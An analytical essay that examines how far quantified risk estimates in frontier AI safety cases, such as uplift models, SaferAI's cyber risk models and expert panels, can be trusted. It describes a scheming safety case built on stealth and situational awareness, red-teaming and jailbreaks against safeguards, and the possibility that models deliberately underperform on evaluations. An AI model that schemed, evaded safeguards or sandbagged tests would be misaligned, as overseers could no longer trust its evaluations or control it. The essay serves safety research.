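# The validity of quantified risk estimates in AI safety cases

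## Safety cases and the risk estimates in them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long written safety cases, and researchers have recently adapted them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Some of these AI safety cases conclude with a numerical risk estimate, such as the yearly probability of a disaster or the expected harm per year.

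Risk estimates in safety cases come from a risk model, a set of assumptions and formulas used to estimate real-world harm from test results. The risk model is separate from the AI model being assessed. Hardly anyone has compared these estimates with what later happened, so it is unclear how far readers can treat them as forecasts.

### Claim, argument and evidence

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case much as safety engineers do, as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". The definition includes the context because a system that is safe enough for one use can be too dangerous for another.

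A safety case has three parts. The claim is what the developer wants to establish. The evidence is test results, records and other observations. The argument connects the evidence to the claim, usually by splitting the claim into smaller claims until each rests on something a person can check.

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a case of this kind about scheming, in which an AI agent covertly works against the people who run it. The company claimed that its agent could not cause severe harm by scheming. It argued that scheming requires both stealth, the ability to act without the overseers noticing, and situational awareness, the ability to know and use facts about oneself, one's setting and one's overseers. It concluded from a set of test tasks that its model lacked both abilities.

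In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reused this case as part of a larger one and found faults in its claim, argument and evidence. The claim left "severe harm" undefined. The argument assumed without proof that every route to harm requires both abilities. This assumption surprised them because safety engineers normally list the hazards first and then argue about each. The evidence only weakly supported the conclusion that the model would lack these abilities in real use.

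### What an evaluation measures

Test tasks like these are evaluations. An evaluation tests, outside real use, what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can stop it from doing. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for AI developers, lists methods including question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming (people attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and human uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system helps people with a task.

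An evaluation measures a model under test conditions. The Google DeepMind tasks were deliberately less realistic than deployment, and Barrett and colleagues list several ways the results could mislead. Extra tools and memory might give a deployed agent stealth that the tested model lacked. A model that recognised a test might behave differently in it. The human scores used for comparison were noisy, and on two of the five tasks the comparison went the other way. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people may later find better ways to draw them out.

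Even a perfect measurement of capability would leave most of the risk unmeasured. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks themselves. A capability score is therefore only an input to a risk model. Such scores often leave out how attackers behave, which targets they choose and how an attack leads to damage. For example, evaluators test AI agents on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) call the results the best public proxy for the ability to carry out long attacks unaided, but add that they do not directly estimate how often real cybercrime succeeds. One reason is that the evaluators fix the attacker's way into the network to keep the runs comparable, while a real attacker first has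 to find a way in.

### Claims about capability and claims about risk

The claim that a system cannot do X is about capability, while the claim that its expected harm is below T is about risk, which safety standards define as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A developer can do much to settle a capability claim in the laboratory, but a risk claim concerns what happens in the world once the system is deployed.

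Expected harm is the average of the possible harms, weighted by their probabilities. If an event that would kill 5,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, its expected harm is five deaths a year. A hazard that kills exactly five people every year has the same expected harm, but an observer could confirm that figure within a few years and might wait centuries to learn anything about the rarer event.

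A developer does not need to estimate how much its AI system adds to the risk of someone building a weapon if the system cannot help anyone build one. Safety researchers call this argument an inability case. It fails once evaluations show that the system can help. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) starts from that point. Its hypothetical developer already knows that its AI assistant would be dangerous without safeguards, so it claims that safeguards keep the expected large-scale harm below a threshold T, which might be a number of deaths or a sum of money per year. To support the claim, the developer needs a risk model of how far the safeguards discourage misuse. The case therefore depends on quantities that the developer cannot measure by testing the assistant, including how many people will try to cause harm and how long they will persist.

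A model's risk can also change while its capability score stays the same. Anterola and colleagues multiply their estimate of AI-enabled harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's own servers and lower for access restricted to approved users. It can exceed 1 when anyone can download the model, because people can then copy it and remove its safety features.

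### Why developers and regulators want numbers

One reason safety cases include quantified risk estimates is to compare them with a risk threshold, the level of estimated risk above which a developer or regulator says a system must not be deployed. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, AI companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated. A threshold stated as a level of risk can be applied only with an estimate in the same units. Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

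Numbers would also let outsiders compare developers, which is hard at present. Anterola and colleagues compare the companies' published thresholds for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's applies when a model gives enough help with serious attacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what the model can do, and applies when it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026 without ever settling on a threshold for it. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, and readers could not tell from the wording which company was being more careful.

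Their remedy for misuse risks is a common unit, the additional expected harm per year under a stated form of release. They acknowledge that every parameter value in their cyber calculation is their own illustrative assumption, and they judge the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number. For the automation of AI research, they measure the pace of AI progress instead of harm.

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Providers can meet these duties by following the EU Code of Practice, but the Code is voluntary and they may show compliance by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to model each systemic risk using "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling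 methods" (Measure 3.3) and to estimate the probability and severity of the harm (Measure 3.4).

Neither measure prescribes a method. An estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and the examples in the text range from a score of "moderate" to a table that pairs a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI, so "state of the art" narrows the choice of method less than it would in an older field. Under Measure 4.1, signatories normally use tiers defined by capabilities to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and they may add risk estimates. A developer can apparently satisfy all three measures without stating any probabilities.

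Measure 4.1 requires signatories to leave a safety margin that takes account of the limits of their assessments, and one of the examples it gives is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". There is very little record of how accurate numerical estimates of AI catastrophe have been.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is even less specific about method. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition gives no figure for how probable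 that harm must be.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception would probably cover an honest estimate that later turned out to be far too low, so the law encourages candor much more strongly than accuracy.

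OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both sets of rules, and the document shows how much discretion those rules allow. OpenAI reports that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. Where practicable, it expresses these estimates as tiers, which are verbal descriptions of what a model could do or help someone do. Staff use "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a tier.

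### The state of practice in late 2026

Most fully quantified safety cases for AI are published worked examples about imaginary developers. In theirs, Clymer and colleagues first have to convert verbal risk levels, like those in companies' frameworks, into numbers. Developers' own risk reports mostly describe risk in words such as "very low". Touzet and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that public attempts to estimate risk largely stopped at measuring capabilities.

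The worked examples can offer little support for their numbers. Barrett and colleagues built their larger case for RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people. The company wants an AI agent to write code for its products and must show that a scheming agent could not do unacceptable harm through that code. The case replaces Google DeepMind's undefined "severe harm" with a quantified threshold, and its top claim carries a target of 1 in 10,000. The paper includes a table of 18 defeaters, or reasons why parts of the case might fail. One of them, still open, is that nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 or assessed how much confidence it deserves. The evidence for the new controls in the case did not yet exist either. The figure is a goal for RobotCorp's engineers rather than an estimate of the risk.

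OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, called safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards". OpenAI acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines it published that day cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation, but only for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. They do not cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* points out. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the new processes the company had introduced.

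### Three readings of a risk figure

If a safety case ends with "the risk is 1 in 1,000 a year", a reader can understand that sentence in at least three ways.

A risk estimate in a safety case may be the output of a risk model. An estimate of 0.001 then means that the formulas give 0.001 if the assumptions hold and the inputs are right. Anyone with the inputs can check this conditional statement by redoing the calculation. Even if the calculation is correct, the real risk could be ten times higher, for instance because the formulas omit a route to harm that nobody thought of. Anterola and colleagues present their cyber figures as conditional estimates of this kind.

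The same sentence may express an assessor's all-things-considered degree of belief. The assessor weighs the risk model's output alongside doubts about the model and about what it leaves out, so two careful people who start from the same output can reach different figures. A year without an incident would not show that either of them was wrong. OpenAI's holistic judgment is similar, though it produces a tier rather than a number.

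A stated probability may also be a forecast from a source with a known record. When a weather service gives a 10% chance of rain, anyone can look up the earlier days with the same forecast and count how many were wet. If about one in ten was, the service is well calibrated at that level, meaning its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. People who know the record can rely on the forecast without understanding how the service produced it.

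A quantified safety case supplies the output of a risk model. A regulator who compares such an estimate with a threshold, or uses estimates to rank two developers, is relying on them like forecasts from a weather service, which has a known record. The question is when, and on what evidence, a reader is justified in relying on a risk model's output in this way.

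## How an evaluation result becomes a risk estimate

A risk model estimates harm by combining an evaluation result with other inputs. Some of these are measurements, such as the time testers needed to get past a safeguard. Others come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements from experts where data are missing. The rest are assumptions that modellers make because the calculation requires them. Two published methods, one for misuse of an AI assistant and one for cyberattacks, give enough detail to sort their inputs this way.

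### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues call their risk model an uplift model. Uplift here is the expected yearly harm with the AI assistant minus the expected yearly harm without it. The model covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An effort counts as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

The measured part of the risk estimate comes from a red team. Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests that represent the route to the harm. The red team tries to get the safeguarded assistant to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each member has got the assistant to fulfil after a given time. A grader scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards).

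Account bans would keep interrupting this work, so the developer leaves the testers' accounts open and adds time to their scores for each ban they would have received. A second red team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers cannot try. The developer then merges the testers' records into one curve and extends it beyond the range of the test.

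That curve describes effort, and estimating harm from it requires six more inputs. Threat specialists estimate all six, using capability evaluations to help with two of them.

| Input | Meaning | Status |
|---|---|---|
| E(r) | Extra time needed to get r harmful requests past the safeguards | Measured by the red team, then extrapolated |
| Q | Requests a novice makes per unit of time with an unguarded assistant | Elicited, using capability evaluations |
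| p₁(t) | Chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds with an unguarded assistant | Elicited, using capability evaluations |
| p₀(t) | The same chance with no assistant | Elicited |
| f(t) | How attempts are distributed by the time attackers invest | Elicited |
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Elicited |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Elicited |

With p₂(t) for the chance of success with the safeguarded assistant, and the notation slightly simplified, the model consists of four equations:

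(1) U = R₂ − R₀

(2) R₀ = a × D × ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt

(3) R₂ = a × D × ∫ p₂(t) f(t) dt

(4) p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

U is the uplift, R₀ is the expected yearly harm with no assistant, and R₂ is the expected yearly harm with the safeguarded assistant. Each integral averages the chance of success over the different amounts of time attackers spend. Multiplying this average by the number of attempts gives the expected successes per year, and multiplying that by D gives the expected yearly harm.

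Equation 4 uses the red team's result and treats safeguards purely as a delay. Suppose a novice with an unguarded assistant would reach a 2% chance of success after three months, and getting past the safeguards takes two more months. With the safeguards, the novice would reach 2% after five months. The safeguards lower the risk because some attackers will have given up by then.

Equation 2 corrects what looks like an error in the printed version, which has p₁ where the definitions call for p₀. The printed equation would compare the assistant with safeguards to the assistant without them, so any safeguard that slowed attackers would make the assistant's uplift appear negative.

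The model also rests on six assumptions:

1. Novices can cause large-scale harm by this route only if they spend at least two weeks on it.
2. A fixed number of attempts takes place each year, spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects the risk only through the time an attempt requires.
5. Novices make the same requests of the safeguarded assistant as they would of an unguarded one, in the same order, but spend longer evading safeguards.
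6. Novices aim to get a fixed number of requests answered per day and would gain little from more.

Clymer and colleagues write that some of these are false, without saying which, and that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that they err towards overstating the risk. (Cautious inputs do not by themselves turn the output into an upper bound.)

The fourth assumption is the hardest to believe. An assistant that makes success more likely may also lead more people to try, or help a successful attacker do more damage, yet the model uses the same a and D with and without the assistant. The third is doubtful too, because one jailbreak (a trick for getting past the safeguards) posted online could help many attackers at once. This wouldn't change the expected harm as long as the average chance of success was right, but it would make several successes in the same year more likely.

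The fifth can produce an unrealistic result. If evading the safeguards took more time than the assistant saved, equation 4 would put the chance of success below that of a novice without AI, even though a real attacker would stop using the assistant.

In the finished safety case, the only evidence given for the assumptions and parameter values is "expert assessment". Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They still think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, but they advise caution wherever a safety case is sensitive to the model's details.

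### A worked example

A small example with made-up numbers shows how sensitive the result can be. In it, attackers make 20 attempts a year and invest one, three or twelve months in each.

| Time invested | Share of attempts | Success without AI | Success with safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 months | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 12 months | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Without AI, the expected number of successes is 20 × (0.25 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.01) = 0.015 a year. With the safeguarded assistant, it is 20 × (0.25 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.04) = 0.045. The uplift, as a difference, is 0.030 extra successes a year, or about one every 33 years. If the risk threshold is 0.01 extra successes a year, the developer must not deploy the assistant.

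Now suppose that only 1% of attackers persist for a year and that the other 4% give up after a month. The expected successes fall to 0.007 without AI and 0.013 with it. The uplift is 0.006, which is below the threshold, so the developer may deploy, even though the assistant, its safeguards and every evaluation result are unchanged.

To get the same reduction from better safeguards, the developer would have to cut the success rate of year-long attempts from 4% to 1.6%. A red team could look for evidence of that improvement, but the share of persistent attackers is much harder to check. With 20 attempts a year, a 5% share would be one year-long attempt every year and a 1% share would be one every five years, and the attackers would try to keep them secret.

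The same distribution affects how quickly a developer must react when safeguards fail. Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment in which someone releases a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks every harmful answer. The risk takes three months to cross the threshold, and the developer has promised to correct any dangerous deployment within one month. The developer has this margin because attempts take a long time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too slow if an attacker with the jailbreak could cause large-scale harm within days.

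### SaferAI's six steps

The research group SaferAI starts from the attack instead of the safeguards. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

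The modellers first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Their lists for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, of which they keep a few that are realistic, have been common and seem likely to change with AI. In one of them, a gang of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company through a flaw in a web application, copies and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom of around $100,000.

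In the second step, the modellers split each scenario into factors that an expert can estimate one at a time:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if every stage succeeds, so its probability of success is the product q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, where each q is the chance of completing one stage after completing the one before it. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining access to a network and moving through it.

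In the third step, the modellers set a baseline value for every factor, assuming that AI gives attackers no real help. They draw on incident reports, past cases and statistics from security companies, mostly from the two or three years before attackers widely adopted AI. These records have large gaps because attackers publish little, and hardly anything about their failures, while victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. In the ransomware scenario, the modellers put the chance that the gang manages to run its code on the victim's machines at 50%, with a range from 20% to 90%, and warned that their sources were weak.

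For the fourth step, the modellers pick benchmarks that can indicate how much an AI model would help. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, each rated for difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find them. Both were still hard for AI models in 2025. The method needs hard benchmarks because leading models can't be distinguished by a benchmark they all complete.

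The fifth step links the benchmarks to the factors. Experts answer questions of a fixed form: if this task is the hardest that an AI model can reliably solve (more than nine times out of ten), how likely is a criminal group with full access to that model to complete this stage of the attack? Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and states how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. The experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers as a group, then revise them privately, and they do not have to agree.

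In the sixth step, the modellers combine the experts' answers by Monte Carlo simulation. They first fit probability curves to each expert's answers. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and calculates the yearly harm. It repeats this many times, and the results form a distribution with an average and a range.

Of these inputs, only the benchmark scores are based entirely on measurement. The baseline values combine records with judgement, and the links from benchmark to factor are elicited. The modellers assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model, that defenders do not respond with new defences, and that each stage either succeeds fully or fails. They also assume that skill at the benchmark tasks gives some indication of skill at social engineering (manipulating people), for which they had no suitable benchmark.

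SaferAI's cyber models leave out safeguards, so they include nothing comparable to the red team's result. But they model AI's effect on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, all of which the uplift model holds fixed. This matters because none of the four factors consistently drove the increase in harm across the nine scenarios.

### What the expert panels produced

SaferAI's first attempt to have experts link benchmark results to risk was a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). It covered a single step, in which a cybercrime group that already has access to a large company's systems develops and deploys malware there. The researchers invited 20 experts in AI and cybersecurity. Seven answered every question at a two-hour online workshop, but the researchers excluded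 two of the seven because they had misunderstood the question.

The experts received a baseline estimate of a 25% chance of success without AI, which professional forecasters had made in another study. They then saw five Cybench tasks, the easiest of which had taken the fastest human team seven minutes and the hardest five and a half hours. They had 15 minutes for each task, including the discussion. They put the chance of success at 30–35% with the AI models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

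The average combines estimates from two groups of experts that disagreed. The organisers had divided the experts to keep the discussions manageable. For the hardest task, one group's final estimates were 70%, 70% and 75%, while the two experts remaining in the other group both said 38%. The first group therefore expected AI to add 45 to 50 percentage points to the baseline, and the second expected it to add 13.

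Everyone had the same information about what the AI model could do, but they disagreed about what it meant for crime. The first group reasoned that an AI model that could solve such hard problems would greatly help the many criminal groups with limited technical skills. The second group thought that puzzles were too tidy to be good evidence about real malware, which involves many connected problems at once, and added that few people know how to use an AI model well for this kind of work. One member of the second group wrote that the discussion had made them think less about how hard the task was and more about whether it resembled a real network.

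Murray and colleagues conclude that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may come from not knowing which measurements are meaningful for real-world use, rather than from having too few measurements. They think building more puzzles of the same kind would not resolve this, and they recommend tests closer to the real activity, such as human uplift studies. They report that some participants felt drawn to raise their estimates from one task to the next because the tasks were ordered by difficulty.

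The second panel worked on the whole ransomware scenario. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert got about 50 questions, covering five benchmark tasks for each of ten factors, and was asked for a best guess, a range and a reason every time. The experts answered twice, with a workshop in between.

The experts' answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than for probabilities. For quantities, the spread also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Part of the difference between quantities and probabilities may arise because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a number of attackers has no such limit. The spread still matters because the yearly harm is a product, so an error in any factor changes the result by the same proportion. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline,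 apparently having overlooked it. Another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

The researchers also examined how well the experts judged their own uncertainty. An expert far from the group's average has some reason to give a wide range, so for each expert they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the ranges and the distance of the best guesses from the group average. A value of 1 would mean that the widest ranges always went with the most unusual guesses, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts adjusted their ranges sensibly and others hardly did. This measure compares the experts only with one another, so all nine could still be far from the truth.

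### The planted errors

Baseline values go through a different check, in which an expert reviews the modellers' estimates. Murray and colleagues planted mistakes to test whether such a review would catch them. One reviewer received a scenario with twelve probabilities, three of which the team had changed, along with the reasons given for them.

The team changed its best guess of the chance that attackers manage to run their code from 50% to a false 85%. The reviewer thought the figures were "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. The team also raised its best guess for gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%, and he again found the estimate a little high. It cut its best guess for collecting the victim's files from 90% to 25%, and he replied that he did not expect this stage to delay attackers much. In all three cases, his opinion was closer to the original estimate than to the false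 one.

Murray and colleagues take this as a sign that the review process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks. The evidence is encouraging but weak. There was only one reviewer, and the team had warned him that the scenario might contain false values. The published record includes only his comments on the three planted values, so readers cannot see how often he objected to genuine ones. His mild reactions to two of the changes suggest that he would have missed smaller errors. Above all, the experiment compares his opinion with the team's, so it would look equally successful if both were wrong in the same direction.

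### Simulated experts

Completing one scenario with a human panel takes each expert up to a month of part-time work. Murray and colleagues therefore used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight scenarios and prompted it to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert looked through the results for implausible values.

Both the human panel and the simulated one estimated the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared. For probabilities, the simulated experts came within 6% of the humans on average and never differed by more than 15%. For quantities, their estimates were up to 70% lower. Such gaps grow when the quantities are multiplied. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 70% lower, their product would be about 97% lower. As a result, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was much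 higher, in places more than ten times the simulated panel's.

The simulated experts also gave a lower risk for some harder tasks than for easier ones, even though they had been instructed that an AI model able to solve the harder task could solve the easier ones too.

With the AI capabilities of October 2025, seven of the nine scenarios had a higher estimated risk than the baseline. The largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs, which depends on social engineering, a skill neither benchmark tests. In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to lower the risk. The simulated experts suggested that unreliable AI tools might get in the attackers' way, but Murray and colleagues attribute part of the drop to how the calculation handles ranges.

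For quantities, they fit a curve whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one. A made-up baseline with a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a highest value of 33 has a mean of 7. If a simulated expert thinks AI raises the most likely value to 3 but gives a highest value of only 9, the mean falls to about 3.7, which counts as an improvement even though the expert thinks AI makes things worse. Similar reversals happened repeatedly because the simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's.

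Murray and colleagues describe their figures as illustrative and ask readers not to treat them as forecasts. They consider the figures better suited to comparisons, such as deciding which stage of an attack to defend first. This seems reasonable, but for eight of the nine scenarios even the comparisons depend on simulated experts that nobody has checked against a human panel.

### Inputs that rise together

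Both methods multiply separately estimated inputs, so it matters whether those inputs are related. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (September 2026) raise this as an unsolved problem in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop they hosted for 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance. The hosts came from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley, SaferAI and several other institutions, so the criticism comes partly from people who build these models.

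Most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified because AI capabilities tend to improve together. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware avoid detection.

Treating the stages of an attack as independent can make a risk estimate much too low. For example, an attack might have five stages, and the AI model might be strong or weak with equal probability. Each stage succeeds 90% of the time with a strong model and 10% of the time with a weak one, so the average for each stage is 50%. A modeller who treats the stages as independent multiplies the five averages together and gets about a 3% chance that the attack succeeds. But a model that is strong at one stage is strong at all of them. The attack therefore succeeds 59% of the time with the strong model and almost never with the weak one, which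 averages to about 30%, nearly ten times the modeller's estimate.

SaferAI's cyber models avoid some of this. The experts estimate the probability at each stage given a stated benchmark score, so a high score raises the probability at every stage linked to that benchmark. Each simulation run also takes all its values from one expert, so an optimist's estimates aren't mixed with a pessimist's.

The risk models omit other connections. Murray and colleagues note that more criminals would probably attempt an attack if attacks succeeded more often, but their method does not link the number of attackers to the probability of success. A more serious omission is that evaluations may understate what an AI model can do, either because testers fail to draw out all its capabilities or because the model deliberately underperforms. Every estimate based on its scores would then be too low at the same time.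 Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to influence the result more than any other parameter once modellers include it.

A risk model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten parameters has 45. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues warn that describing these relationships can require new parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of adding them. They see this as a strong practical argument for keeping risk models small, though with fewer factors, experts have to answer broader and vaguer questions.

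## Estimates that assume their own model is right

The methods described so far estimate how likely or how large a harm would be if the risk model is right. Someone deciding whether to deploy an AI system needs a probability that also allows for the risk model being wrong. The two can differ greatly for rare catastrophes. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) sets out how they are related. The paper discusses asteroid impacts and particle accelerator accidents, but its reasoning applies to any report that arrives at a very small probability.

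### The term a report leaves out

Let X stand for the catastrophe happening and A for the report's argument being sound. The report gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The decision depends on P(X), the probability of catastrophe all told:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The second product is the risk that remains because the argument may be flawed. A report can't fully account for this risk, because any estimate it gives of its own reliability is another argument that may be flawed.

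Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument very solid and allows only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is. Multiplied together, these add one in a million to the estimate, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much better explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident. The formula also covers reports that give a catastrophe zero probability. In that case P(X|A), the probability if the argument is sound, is zero, but the overall probability P(X) can still be above zero.

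The correction matters only when the estimated probability is very low and the stakes are very high. Ord and colleagues give the example of a small addition that might turn 10% into 10.001%, which nobody would notice, or 0.001% into 0.002%, which doubles the risk. An extra one-in-a-million chance deserves attention if the outcome is a billion deaths, but not if it is a house fire.

### Theory, model and calculation

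Risk analysts usually distinguish parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the values put into a risk model, from model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the risk model has the right structure at all. Ord and colleagues find this division too coarse, because it leaves out errors in the background theory and plain mistakes in the arithmetic. They divide the soundness of an argument into three conditions:

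P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

T means that the theories are adequate, M that the model built on them is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. C is treated as independent of T and M, since a person can make an arithmetic mistake with a good model or a bad one.

A theory or model is adequate if it predicts the features that matter as precisely as the purpose requires, even if it isn't strictly true. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics, for example, although physicists have replaced it for other purposes. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their uplift model's assumptions are false, but these may do no harm if the estimate is still close enough to the real risk for the decision at hand.

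All three conditions can fail in an AI risk estimate. SaferAI's method depends on a theory that benchmark scores indicate what criminals could do with an AI model, and the two groups of experts in its pilot study disagreed about this. The uplift model relies on two modelling choices, treating safeguards purely as a delay and holding the number of attackers fixed. Its second equation is misprinted, and the same error in the code would ruin the calculation.

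Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often papers and calculations contain errors. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but by one statistical estimate the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Even that rate probably understates how many papers have serious flaws, because a journal retracts a paper only after someone notices the flaw. Hospital studies suggested that 1–2% of drug doses were wrong, and Ord and colleagues inferred that it is reasonable to assume risk analysts have a 1 in 1,000 chance of error per simple calculation. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

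Longer arguments have more places for errors. One safety analysis for a particle accelerator used about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly risk of destroying the Earth in one particular way was below two in a billion. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times that limit.

These error rates come from medicine and the natural sciences, so they are only a rough guide to the rate for AI risk models. That rate is probably higher, since the models are new, depend heavily on judgement and have had few outside reviewers. One such reviewer, the evaluation group METR, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk from its models automating research was very low. Adjusting an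 input can't express this doubt, because it is a doubt about A.

### An invented AI safety case

Suppose a safety case puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 per year. A reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk model is inadequate, and that the yearly risk would be 1% if it is.

P(X) = 0.0001 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.00008 + 0.002 = 0.00208

The result is about 1 in 480, roughly 20 times the estimate in the safety case. The possibility that the risk model is inadequate accounts for 96% of the result.

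In this situation, the developer gains little by lowering the modelled risk. If new safeguards cut the modelled risk to one in a million but did not change the risk in the cases the model gets wrong, the total risk would fall only from 1 in 480 to 1 in 500. Halving the doubt about the risk model would lower it to about 1 in 920.

A reader who doesn't know how dangerous the system would be if the risk model failed can work backwards from the threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000 and a 20% chance that the risk model fails, the system is acceptable only if the risk given failure is below about 0.46%. The developer then has to explain what would keep the risk that low if its analysis were wrong, such as being able to withdraw the system quickly.

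Ord and colleagues applied this test to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running it. To stay within that limit, even if the safety report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of the Earth's destruction given such a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

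### Why Monte Carlo intervals do not cover this doubt

A Monte Carlo simulation gives a risk estimate with a range that reflects uncertainty about the parameters. Every run uses the same formula, so if the formula omits a route to harm, no run includes the risk from that route. Readers may still take the range to cover all uncertainty about the estimate.

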